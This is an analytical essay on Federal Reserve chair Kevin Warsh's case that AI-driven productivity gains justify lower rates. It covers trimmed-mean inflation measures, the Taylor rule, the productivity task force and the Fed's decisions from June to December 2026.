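But a simple rule reacts only after inflation has moved, which is the delay Warsh complains about. It also needs a value for r*, which AI may change. Adding the output gap would make the rule respond sooner but would bring back the problem Orphanides found. Hetzel's preferred rule avoids both problems by responding to changes in the strain on the economy's capacity, though officials still have to judge which changes will last.

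Cochrane agrees with Kedia that the Fed relies too much on forecasts, but he is less confident that anyone has a replacement. He is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, where Warsh also worked, and he supports Warsh's plan to re-examine the Fed's models. In his May column he called the inflation of the early 2020s a "collective, conceptual, institutional failure" and noted that other forecasters had not reliably done better. He wanted the Fed to "act with more humility" and to stop acting on forecasts that have proved unreliable. He also thought the debate had moved on, since tariffs and the war with Iran had left the Fed with a problem more like the one it faced in 1979 than like an AI boom.

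Humility about forecasts is a reason for the Fed to avoid large moves based on a single forecast, which is enough to reject an aggressive rate cut based on expected AI productivity gains. But the Fed can't choose a rate from humility alone, because every rate suits some forecasts better than others.

### Warsh's answer: correct mistakes fast

Warsh answered this kind of criticism by saying that policymakers must make informed judgements and change course when they are wrong. "If mistakes are made," he told Senator Mike Rounds, policymakers "need to correct them fast." He wanted fewer public forecasts and more open argument inside the committee, so that officials could change their minds more easily. He also told Senator Lummis that central bankers should be able to "react when we have good data", which is closer to Musalem's position than to Warsh's earlier talk of a bet.

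An early cut would be much safer if the Fed could correct a mistake quickly. In the example, this lowers the break-even odds from 67 to 40 percent. But the Fed must first recognise the mistake, and the productivity data are too slow to reveal it. The Fed would have to watch inflation instead, and a cut takes months to affect prices. Warsh's plan therefore depends on a measure of inflation that shows early on whether a cut was a mistake.

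### How trimmed averages work

Economists can calculate the trimmed averages that Warsh prefers in several ways. Suppose households spend equal amounts on ten things, whose prices change over a year by −12, −3, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 24 percent:

| Measure | What it leaves out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Nothing | 3.0% |
| Equal trim | The two lowest and two highest | 2.0% |
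| Unequal trim | The two lowest and three highest | 1.6% |
| Median | All but the middle two | 2.0% |

The best-known version, from the Dallas Fed, uses an unequal trim. Each month its economists sort 177 categories of spending by price change. They drop the bottom 24 percent of spending and the top 31 percent, then average the rest. In February 2026 this removed phones and related equipment, whose prices were falling at an annual rate of 51 percent, and moving and storage services, whose prices were rising at a rate of 385 percent, according to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?*

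The trimmed mean has advantages over core inflation, which leaves out the same categories every month, even when the most extreme price change is in another category. In *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (2026), the economist Peter Rupert argues that a trimmed mean is a more efficient estimate of the inflation that the headline figure is meant to measure, rather than a "softer" number. The trimmed mean has not always been lower than core inflation, either. From 2005 to 2018, its first estimates averaged 1.78 percent, against 1.61 percent for core inflation.

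### Why the trimmed average was low in 2026

In the year to April 2026, headline PCE inflation was 3.8 percent and core inflation 3.3 percent, but the trimmed mean was only 2.3 percent, according to the Dallas Fed's *Trimmed Mean PCE inflation rate* (2026). With r* at 1.1 percent and no output gap, the Taylor rule prescribes a policy rate of about 5.1 percent using core inflation and about 3.6 percent using the trimmed mean. The actual rate was 3.50 to 3.75 percent, so using the trimmed mean instead of core inflation removed the rule's case for a large increase but did not justify a cut.

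The Dallas Fed's own economists Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie advised caution about the trimmed mean in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*. The unequal trim suits the years 1977 to 2009, when the largest price falls were usually more extreme than the largest rises, so an equal trim would have made inflation look too high. By early 2026 that pattern had disappeared, mainly because more goods were rising sharply in price, which is what tariffs would cause. The old trim was therefore removing too many increases. The trimmed mean normally predicts future headline inflation better than core inflation does, but the economists found that core did better in periods like this one.

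A follow-up, *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge*, uses new cut-offs chosen from data that included all of the 1970s. The new measure removes nearly equal shares of the highest and lowest price changes. It put inflation at 2.6 percent in the year to June 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the original trimmed mean and a core rate in the middle of the 3 percent range. The follow-up concludes that some of the strength in core inflation was probably temporary, but that the original trimmed mean was too low. This supports Warsh's view that core inflation overstated the trend, though by less than his preferred measure suggests.

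The original measure also has a poor record as an early warning. In 2021, headline and core inflation passed 3 percent in April, but the trimmed mean didn't until November. If the Fed cut rates because it expected AI productivity gains and relied on the trimmed mean to detect a mistake, it could notice seven months later than it would with headline or core inflation, which would make it hard to correct the mistake quickly.

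Trimming also tends to hide the effect of the AI boom on prices. A 17 percent increase in software prices is likely to be among the price changes the Dallas Fed drops. Warsh can defend leaving it out if it happens only once. If AI keeps pushing up the prices of different products in turn, the trimmed mean could miss much of the effect.

Employ America called the timing of Warsh's preference for the trimmed mean "awfully convenient", since that measure was among the most favourable to lower rates. It also recalled that during the financial crisis of the late 2000s he had cited high inflation caused by commodity prices, the kind of price change he now wanted to ignore. Furman saw nothing unreasonable in the measure. According to the journalist Ann Saphir, he noted that the Cleveland Fed's median had also declined, though to 2.8 percent, which was higher than the trimmed mean.

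The Fed can use a trimmed average to estimate the inflation trend without making it the target. Money and Banking's *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?* separates these two uses because the public needs a fixed number to hold the Fed accountable. Brookings warns that changing that number after five years of missing it would look like making the target easier to hit.

### Would a billion prices measure productivity better?

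Warsh's other proposal was a survey of a billion prices. He told Senator Cortez Masto that he was most interested in "that 500 million and one price", meaning the median price change.

The number of prices is probably not the main weakness of the current data. Field staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect about 90,000 prices a month, while the private firm PriceStats tracks more than 500,000 a day, according to Money and Banking. If individual price changes typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and the bureau drew its sample at random, its average would have a typical error of only:

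10 ÷ √90,000 ≈ 0.03 percentage points

Real samples are messier, so the true error is larger. Even with a billion prices, statisticians would still have to decide what counts as the same product when quality changes. Private data can arrive faster, which would help the Fed notice a mistake.

Better price data could improve the productivity figures, because overstated inflation makes output growth look too low, as Greenspan suspected in the 1990s. Researchers are studying whether records of individual purchases can help value improvements in retail goods. But many of AI's expected gains are in services such as lending and legal work, where retail purchase records don't help measure quality. The survey also wouldn't improve the count of hours worked.

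Trimmed averages would not help measure productivity. Prices might fall most in an industry where AI had cut costs sharply, and a trimmed average would exclude those falls.

The inflation analyst Omair Sharif noted that government agencies already use a good deal of private price data. He thought the quick way to improve inflation statistics was to persuade Congress to give agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics more money and staff for projects already under way, according to Kitco's *Warsh's quest for better inflation data is a well-worn, difficult pursuit* (2026).

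## The Fed's decisions under Warsh, June to December 2026

By early December 2026, almost seven months after the Senate confirmed Warsh, the Fed had not cut interest rates. The committee held the policy rate in June and July, raised it by a quarter point in September and held it again in October. Economists expected a second increase on 9 December. Warsh kept talking about AI, but in his major speeches he no longer used it to call for lower rates.

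### June: a hold and five task forces

Inflation had risen by the time Warsh chaired his first meeting. PCE inflation was 3.8 percent in the year to April, up from 2.8 percent in the figures available at his hearing, and core inflation was 3.3 percent, up from 3.0 percent. On 17 June the committee kept the policy rate at 3.50 to 3.75 percent, according to EconomicGreenfield's *Kevin Warsh's June 17, 2026 Press Conference* (2026).

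Warsh would have struggled to win a vote for a cut. In March, the median official still expected roughly one cut by the end of the year. At the June meeting, 17 officials projected flat or rising rates, according to the economist Ethan Harris in *My Warsh decoder ring*.

That afternoon Warsh announced five task forces. They cover the Fed's communications, its balance sheet, its data sources, its framework for understanding inflation, and productivity and jobs (Washington Examiner, *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*, 2026). Outside advisers help lead them, and Fed staff support them.

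At the press conference he described "a race between supply and demand", which fairly summarizes the dispute over his second premise. In April he had guessed that AI would add more to supply than to demand, but this time he didn't say which was ahead. "The good news for you is, we have a task force for that," he said, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

Warsh ended his remarks to reporters that day by saying he had heard at the meeting that strong growth led by productivity was "not something that we fear, but something we embrace". This is the weaker version of his argument, which gives no reason to cut rates. With inflation at 3.8 percent, officials who wanted higher rates did not need to cite fast growth.

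### Who leads the task force on productivity and jobs

On 9 July, the Fed named the task force's three leaders: Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, the Microsoft executive who runs Xbox (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). Warsh asked them to study how fast and how far new technologies are spreading, and what this means for the Fed's employment and inflation goals.

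All three have direct financial ties to the AI industry, which Senator Warnock's office criticized in August in its *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026). Warsh had defended the way he chose them when the subject came up at his press conference on 29 July.

People who build and finance AI know things about it that central bankers do not, but they also gain if investors and officials expect a boom. Kennedy had warned Warsh in April about hype from people with stock to sell, and the Fed was now taking advice on AI from people with a stake in the industry. Their ties to the industry could also limit what they say in public. Andreessen said that Jones attended the task force's November conference but did not speak because Anthropic was preparing to go public (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

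Industry experience can also point the other way. Sharma's Xbox business was raising its console prices that summer, during the memory-chip shortage.

### Sintra and the July testimony

On 1 July, at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, Warsh called AI a "paradigm shift" that would probably benefit the United States greatly in the medium term. He thought the revolution was only in its "first or second inning", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race* (2026). He therefore expected most of AI's effects to come much later, consistent with his admission in December 2025 that the gains would take a while to spread. This delay makes the gains less relevant to the next few rate decisions.

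He was less forthcoming about the near term. Asked at Sintra whether the AI buildout was raising inflation, he said, "I'm not going to make a judgment now." Harris found it odd that a Fed chair had no view on a question that was already affecting policy. Two weeks later, Warsh told senators he suspected AI investment would raise measured prices over the next 12 months.

The House Financial Services Committee questioned Warsh on 14 July. He called AI "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime" and compared it to earlier technologies that had made the country richer, FedScoop reported. "There'll be more labor, there'll be more wages," he told Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican. He then added that this would happen if AI followed earlier trends, and that this technology shock was probably larger than previous ones.

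The condition matters because a shock larger than all earlier ones might not follow their pattern. If AI replaces workers much faster than computers did, for example, the number of jobs computers eventually created is a poor guide to how many AI will create or how soon. In the Senate, Warnock asked what would happen if AI investment failed, a possibility Warsh himself discussed in November.

### The July hold and the Jackson Hole speech

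The committee held rates again on 29 July. Warsh later said that all officials agreed that the labour market was stable, output solid and inflation too high. He said "a good majority" had preferred to wait for news about supply chains, investment and geopolitics before deciding whether to change rates. The rest presumably wanted an increase, since they too thought inflation was too high.

Investors then sold long-term government bonds, which pushed up their yields. The economist Robin Brooks argues in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (2026) that this left Warsh no choice but to sound hawkish in his next big speech, to keep long-term rates from rising further.

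Warsh gave that speech on 28 August at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said that "the potential for substantially higher growth is on the rise" and that AI was progressing faster than even its evangelists had predicted. He also cited reports that the two leading AI labs were together selling tokens, the units of text they charge for, at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times the rate a year earlier.

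These sales are some evidence that buyers find AI useful, but they don't measure how much firms gain from it. A company that spends $1 million on tokens and saves $1 million in wages has not lowered its total costs, so it has no saving to pass on to its customers.

In 2025 Warsh had forecast a productivity boom. At Jackson Hole he asked whether AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, and added, "And if so, when?" He left the question to the task force and said its recommendations would "have no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture", though he expected them to help with future decisions.

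With that sentence, Warsh set aside his fourth premise, at least for the time being. He had wanted the Fed to bet on productivity gains before the data confirmed them, but he now told investors that the Fed's own study of AI would not affect its current decisions.

His account of the economy gave no support to a rate cut either:

- **Jobs.** Unemployment was 4.1 percent, and he considered the labour market consistent with full employment.
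- **Demand.** Investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9 percent over four quarters. He thought AI probably accounted for more than half of the growth in capital spending in 2026. Consumer spending had risen by more than 2 percent after inflation.
- **Credit.** Housing and agriculture were under strain, but he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive overall.
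- **Prices.** PCE inflation was 3.7 percent over 12 months and 4.1 percent, at an annual rate, over the latest six. It had therefore been running faster in the more recent half of the year.

Warsh said that the summer's milder price reports "do not tell me that underlying trends have meaningfully improved". In April he had told the Senate that the inflation trend was "quite favorable".

He also said he would be satisfied with interest rates only if the Fed was confident that underlying inflation was moving to its target "clearly and at sufficient speed", and that otherwise it had "work to do". This standard requires evidence from inflation itself, so a forecast that AI will lower it later is not enough. But he did not define "sufficient speed", and he rejected calls to explain in advance how he would respond to new data. He said economists did not yet understand the economy well enough to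 rely on a formula such as the Taylor rule.

### September and October: an increase, then a divided hold

In September the committee voted unanimously to raise the policy rate by a quarter point, to 3.75 to 4.00 percent. Brooks had expected the increase but thought Warsh would soften it with mixed signals. He was surprised by how hawkish the press conference was.

The increase was small compared with the rise in inflation since Warsh's hearing. The table shows the policy rate minus core PCE inflation. The autumn figure of 3.3 percent is Bowman's estimate for October, and the last row assumes core inflation stays at that rate.

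| | Policy rate (%) | Core inflation (%) | Rate after inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsh's hearing, April | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| First meeting, June | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| After the September increase | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| After a quarter-point increase in December | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Because inflation rose, the Fed let credit get slightly looser by holding its rate in June and July, which is the reverse of Warsh's third premise. The September increase only brought the after-inflation rate back to its April level. Another increase would still leave it below 1.1 percent, the committee's March estimate of the neutral rate.

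Policy was tighter than these figures show if borrowers expected inflation to fall. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that medium-term inflation expectations were mostly stable. Assuming expected inflation of 2 percent, the after-inflation rate was 1.9 percent following the September increase.

The committee held rates on 28 October, although Cook and Hammack wanted another increase. Both had paid close attention to the demand AI creates. The minutes showed broad support for raising rates further, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026), so members disagreed mainly about when to do it.

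### The San Francisco speech

On 16 November Warsh opened the task force's conference at the San Francisco Fed with a speech published as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). He used the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", which he had used in August. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump had issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the new term. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The Fed's documents now use it for AI in general, including the chatbots that offices already use, so the change of wording does not show that Warsh expects more from the technology than before.

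Fed staff had begun to model how AI might affect the economy. Warsh described three outcomes, which he called "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes them at length:

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners of capital share the gains | Stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
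| AI displaces many workers | Above its long-run average | Higher than at full employment |
| AI disappoints and share prices fall | Slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | Rises more notably |

Warsh did not say what the Fed should do in each case. The argument for lower rates is clearest in the third, because spending would weaken and unemployment would rise. In the second, a cut would help mainly with cyclical rather than structural unemployment.

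The first scenario is closest to the boom he promised in 2025, and its effect on rates is the most disputed. Three days earlier, Jefferson had said again that permanently faster productivity growth might raise interest rates. Rugaber notes that this could happen even if inflation declined. Two of the speech's three scenarios could therefore justify a cut, but in both the reason would be unemployment, not AI holding down prices.

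None of the scenarios covered the Fed's situation that month, in which AI investment was raising prices before AI had done much for productivity. Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech, although the government had reported the week before that inflation had accelerated in October and that smartphone prices had risen at the fastest pace on record. The speech opened a conference on productivity and jobs, so it did not have to cover inflation, but several of his colleagues had just blamed the AI buildout for it, and Warsh said that AI had "important implications for monetary policy".

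### Could AI speed up innovation itself?

Warsh's most ambitious claim in the speech was that AI "could supercharge idea generation". He said it seemed to be changing the method and speed of innovation, which could keep growth well above its long-run average.

Using AI to speed up research raises productivity growth for as long as the faster pace lasts, while using it to do existing work more cheaply raises productivity only once. Suppose researchers make ten discoveries a year, and each raises the economy's productivity by 0.1 percent. Productivity then grows by about 1 percent a year. If AI helps them make 20 discoveries a year, productivity grows by about 2 percent a year.

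The faster pace might not last. If the easiest discoveries come first, researchers may need more and more help from AI to keep finding 20 a year. A discovery also has to go through testing, manufacturing and sometimes regulatory approval before it raises output, and AI may not speed up those steps as much.

If Warsh is right about innovation, his case for "structurally" lower inflation is stronger. But lasting growth would probably also raise the neutral rate, which would weaken his case for lower interest rates.

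Warsh said productivity growth had been reasonably strong, "but it hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". He had been less cautious 11 months earlier, when he suggested to Sadi Khan that the economy might already be growing faster than the statistics showed.

### What the task force heard

At the conference, Warsh heard the kind of company anecdotes he had wanted the Fed to take seriously. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), he moderated three of the four discussions. The speakers included both academic economists and chief executives.

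Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told him that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent, Brown reported. The two figures are consistent, since each feature would need a fifth of the labour. As with the banks that used AI to review loan documents, Affirm's total saving depends on how much of its costs go to that one task.

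Patrick Collison of Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. This may be an early sign that AI makes it easier to start a company. But many of those businesses will be tiny, and some will take customers from existing firms.

Erik Wexler, who runs the large nonprofit health system Providence, said AI tools that transcribe appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. If the doctors use that time to see more patients, the gain is large, but the main productivity figures would not count it because they exclude nonprofits. His example supports Warsh's complaint about official data.

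Andreessen said that even with AI, productivity "just simply may not grow very much". In his view, industries such as technology and media change quickly, but regulation and limited competition slow change in others, such as health care, education and housing, which account for some of Americans' biggest expenses. He said that these slower industries were "not legally allowed to have rapid change". AI might therefore also destroy fewer jobs than people feared.

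Andreessen's argument is a problem for both Warsh's first and second premises. If households spend half their money in the slow industries, AI has to lower price growth in the other half by two percentage points to bring overall inflation down by one. The example of Wexler's doctors suggests that Andreessen may have separated the slow industries from the rest too sharply, since they work in one of the industries he thinks will resist change.

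### The December meeting and the president

Forecasters and investors expected the committee to raise rates again on 9 December. The consulting firm RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) predicted a quarter-point increase, to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent, to cool what it called "torrid aggregate demand". Economists polled by Reuters also expected a December increase and thought another was likely in early 2027, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026).

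Waller was one of the governors who thought AI could raise productivity significantly, but with inflation too high, he still supported a quarter-point rate increase in December and did not rule out a larger one.

A policy rate of 4.00 to 4.25 percent would be only a quarter point below the rate in July 2025, when Warsh criticized the Fed for its "hesitancy to cut rates."

Trump had said on the morning of Warsh's hearing that he would be disappointed if the new chair did not cut rates right away. Instead, Warsh's first rate change was an increase, and his second looked likely to be one too. In early December, Trump told reporters that Warsh had called him to say the economy was in great shape. Brooks took the call as one of three reasons to expect a hawkish meeting, because a strong economy can bear higher rates. Once (2026) wrote in *Fed rate hike all but certain* that the call added political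 noise to a decision that markets already took for granted.

Trump said the call was about the state of the economy, an ordinary subject for a Fed chair and a president. But it took place shortly before a vote on rates, and senators had spent much of the April hearing asking whether Warsh would be independent of Trump. A rate increase on 9 December would be some evidence that he was, since Trump had wanted lower rates.

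### Did Warsh drop the argument or postpone it?

Warsh may have abandoned his argument when inflation rose during these six months. He voted for a rate increase, told investors that AI research would not affect current decisions, and stopped describing the inflation trend as favourable. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) also describes him as more speculative about AI than before his nomination. In San Francisco he called the conference's aim, "to ask the right questions", "a humble one".

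On 13 July, the day before the House hearing, Harris argued that Warsh had two ways to reassure people who doubted his commitment to the 2 percent target. He could distance himself from the idea that productivity would lower inflation, or he could gain time by promising emphatically to meet the target. Harris thought Warsh had chosen to gain time. As evidence, he cited Warsh's repeated praise of productivity growth, his refusal to discuss AI's near-term effect on prices, and above all the task force. Harris called its three leaders "true believers" who all agreed that AI would make rate cuts possible. He wrote that they did not need to meet because everyone already knew what they would conclude.

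Andreessen said in November that productivity may barely grow, so he is not certain to recommend lower rates. But he blamed regulation, not the technology, so he could still tell the Fed that AI would raise productivity a great deal if the law allowed it.

Harris's method is also weak in that almost anything Warsh said or left out could support his theory. He treats Warsh's promises to control inflation as a sign that Warsh has something to hide, and Warsh's silence about AI and prices as a sign of what he really thinks. Harris himself warns that people tend to find what they are looking for in vague signals. The September rate increase, which came after Harris wrote, is better evidence than Warsh's statements or silences because it carried a downside. It shows that Warsh was doing more than stalling with words.

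But a rate increase in September doesn't prove that Warsh changed his mind about AI, because someone who expects productivity to bring inflation down in 2029 can still want higher rates in 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics*, warned on the day of the Jackson Hole speech that Warsh's hawkish appearance could be deceiving. A supportive opinion column, the Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026), presented the same speech as a defence of faster growth. It described the speech's larger question as whether AI and investment were raising the rate at which the economy could grow without inflation.

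Brooks's explanation fits either reading. If rising bond yields forced Warsh to sound hawkish in August, his remarks that month are weak evidence of what he believes, and he might return to the argument once the pressure eases.

Postponement fits the record better, because Warsh has not publicly withdrawn his forecast of a boom. In practice he gave up the fourth premise, that the Fed should act before the data confirm the gains. The weaker version of his argument may have influenced him over the summer. A chair who doesn't fear fast growth would be slower to raise rates, and the Fed waited until September to raise them, although PCE inflation had been at 3.8 percent in April. However, Warsh gave other reasons for waiting in July.

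His behaviour when inflation starts to fall will be more revealing. If he then calls for rate cuts based on AI productivity gains while core inflation is still near 3 percent, Harris will have been right. If he waits until inflation is clearly on its way to 2 percent, as he promised at Jackson Hole, his beliefs about AI will matter much less. The task force may make him take a position sooner. Warsh asked all five groups for recommendations by the end of 2026, though he said in October that some might miss the deadline.
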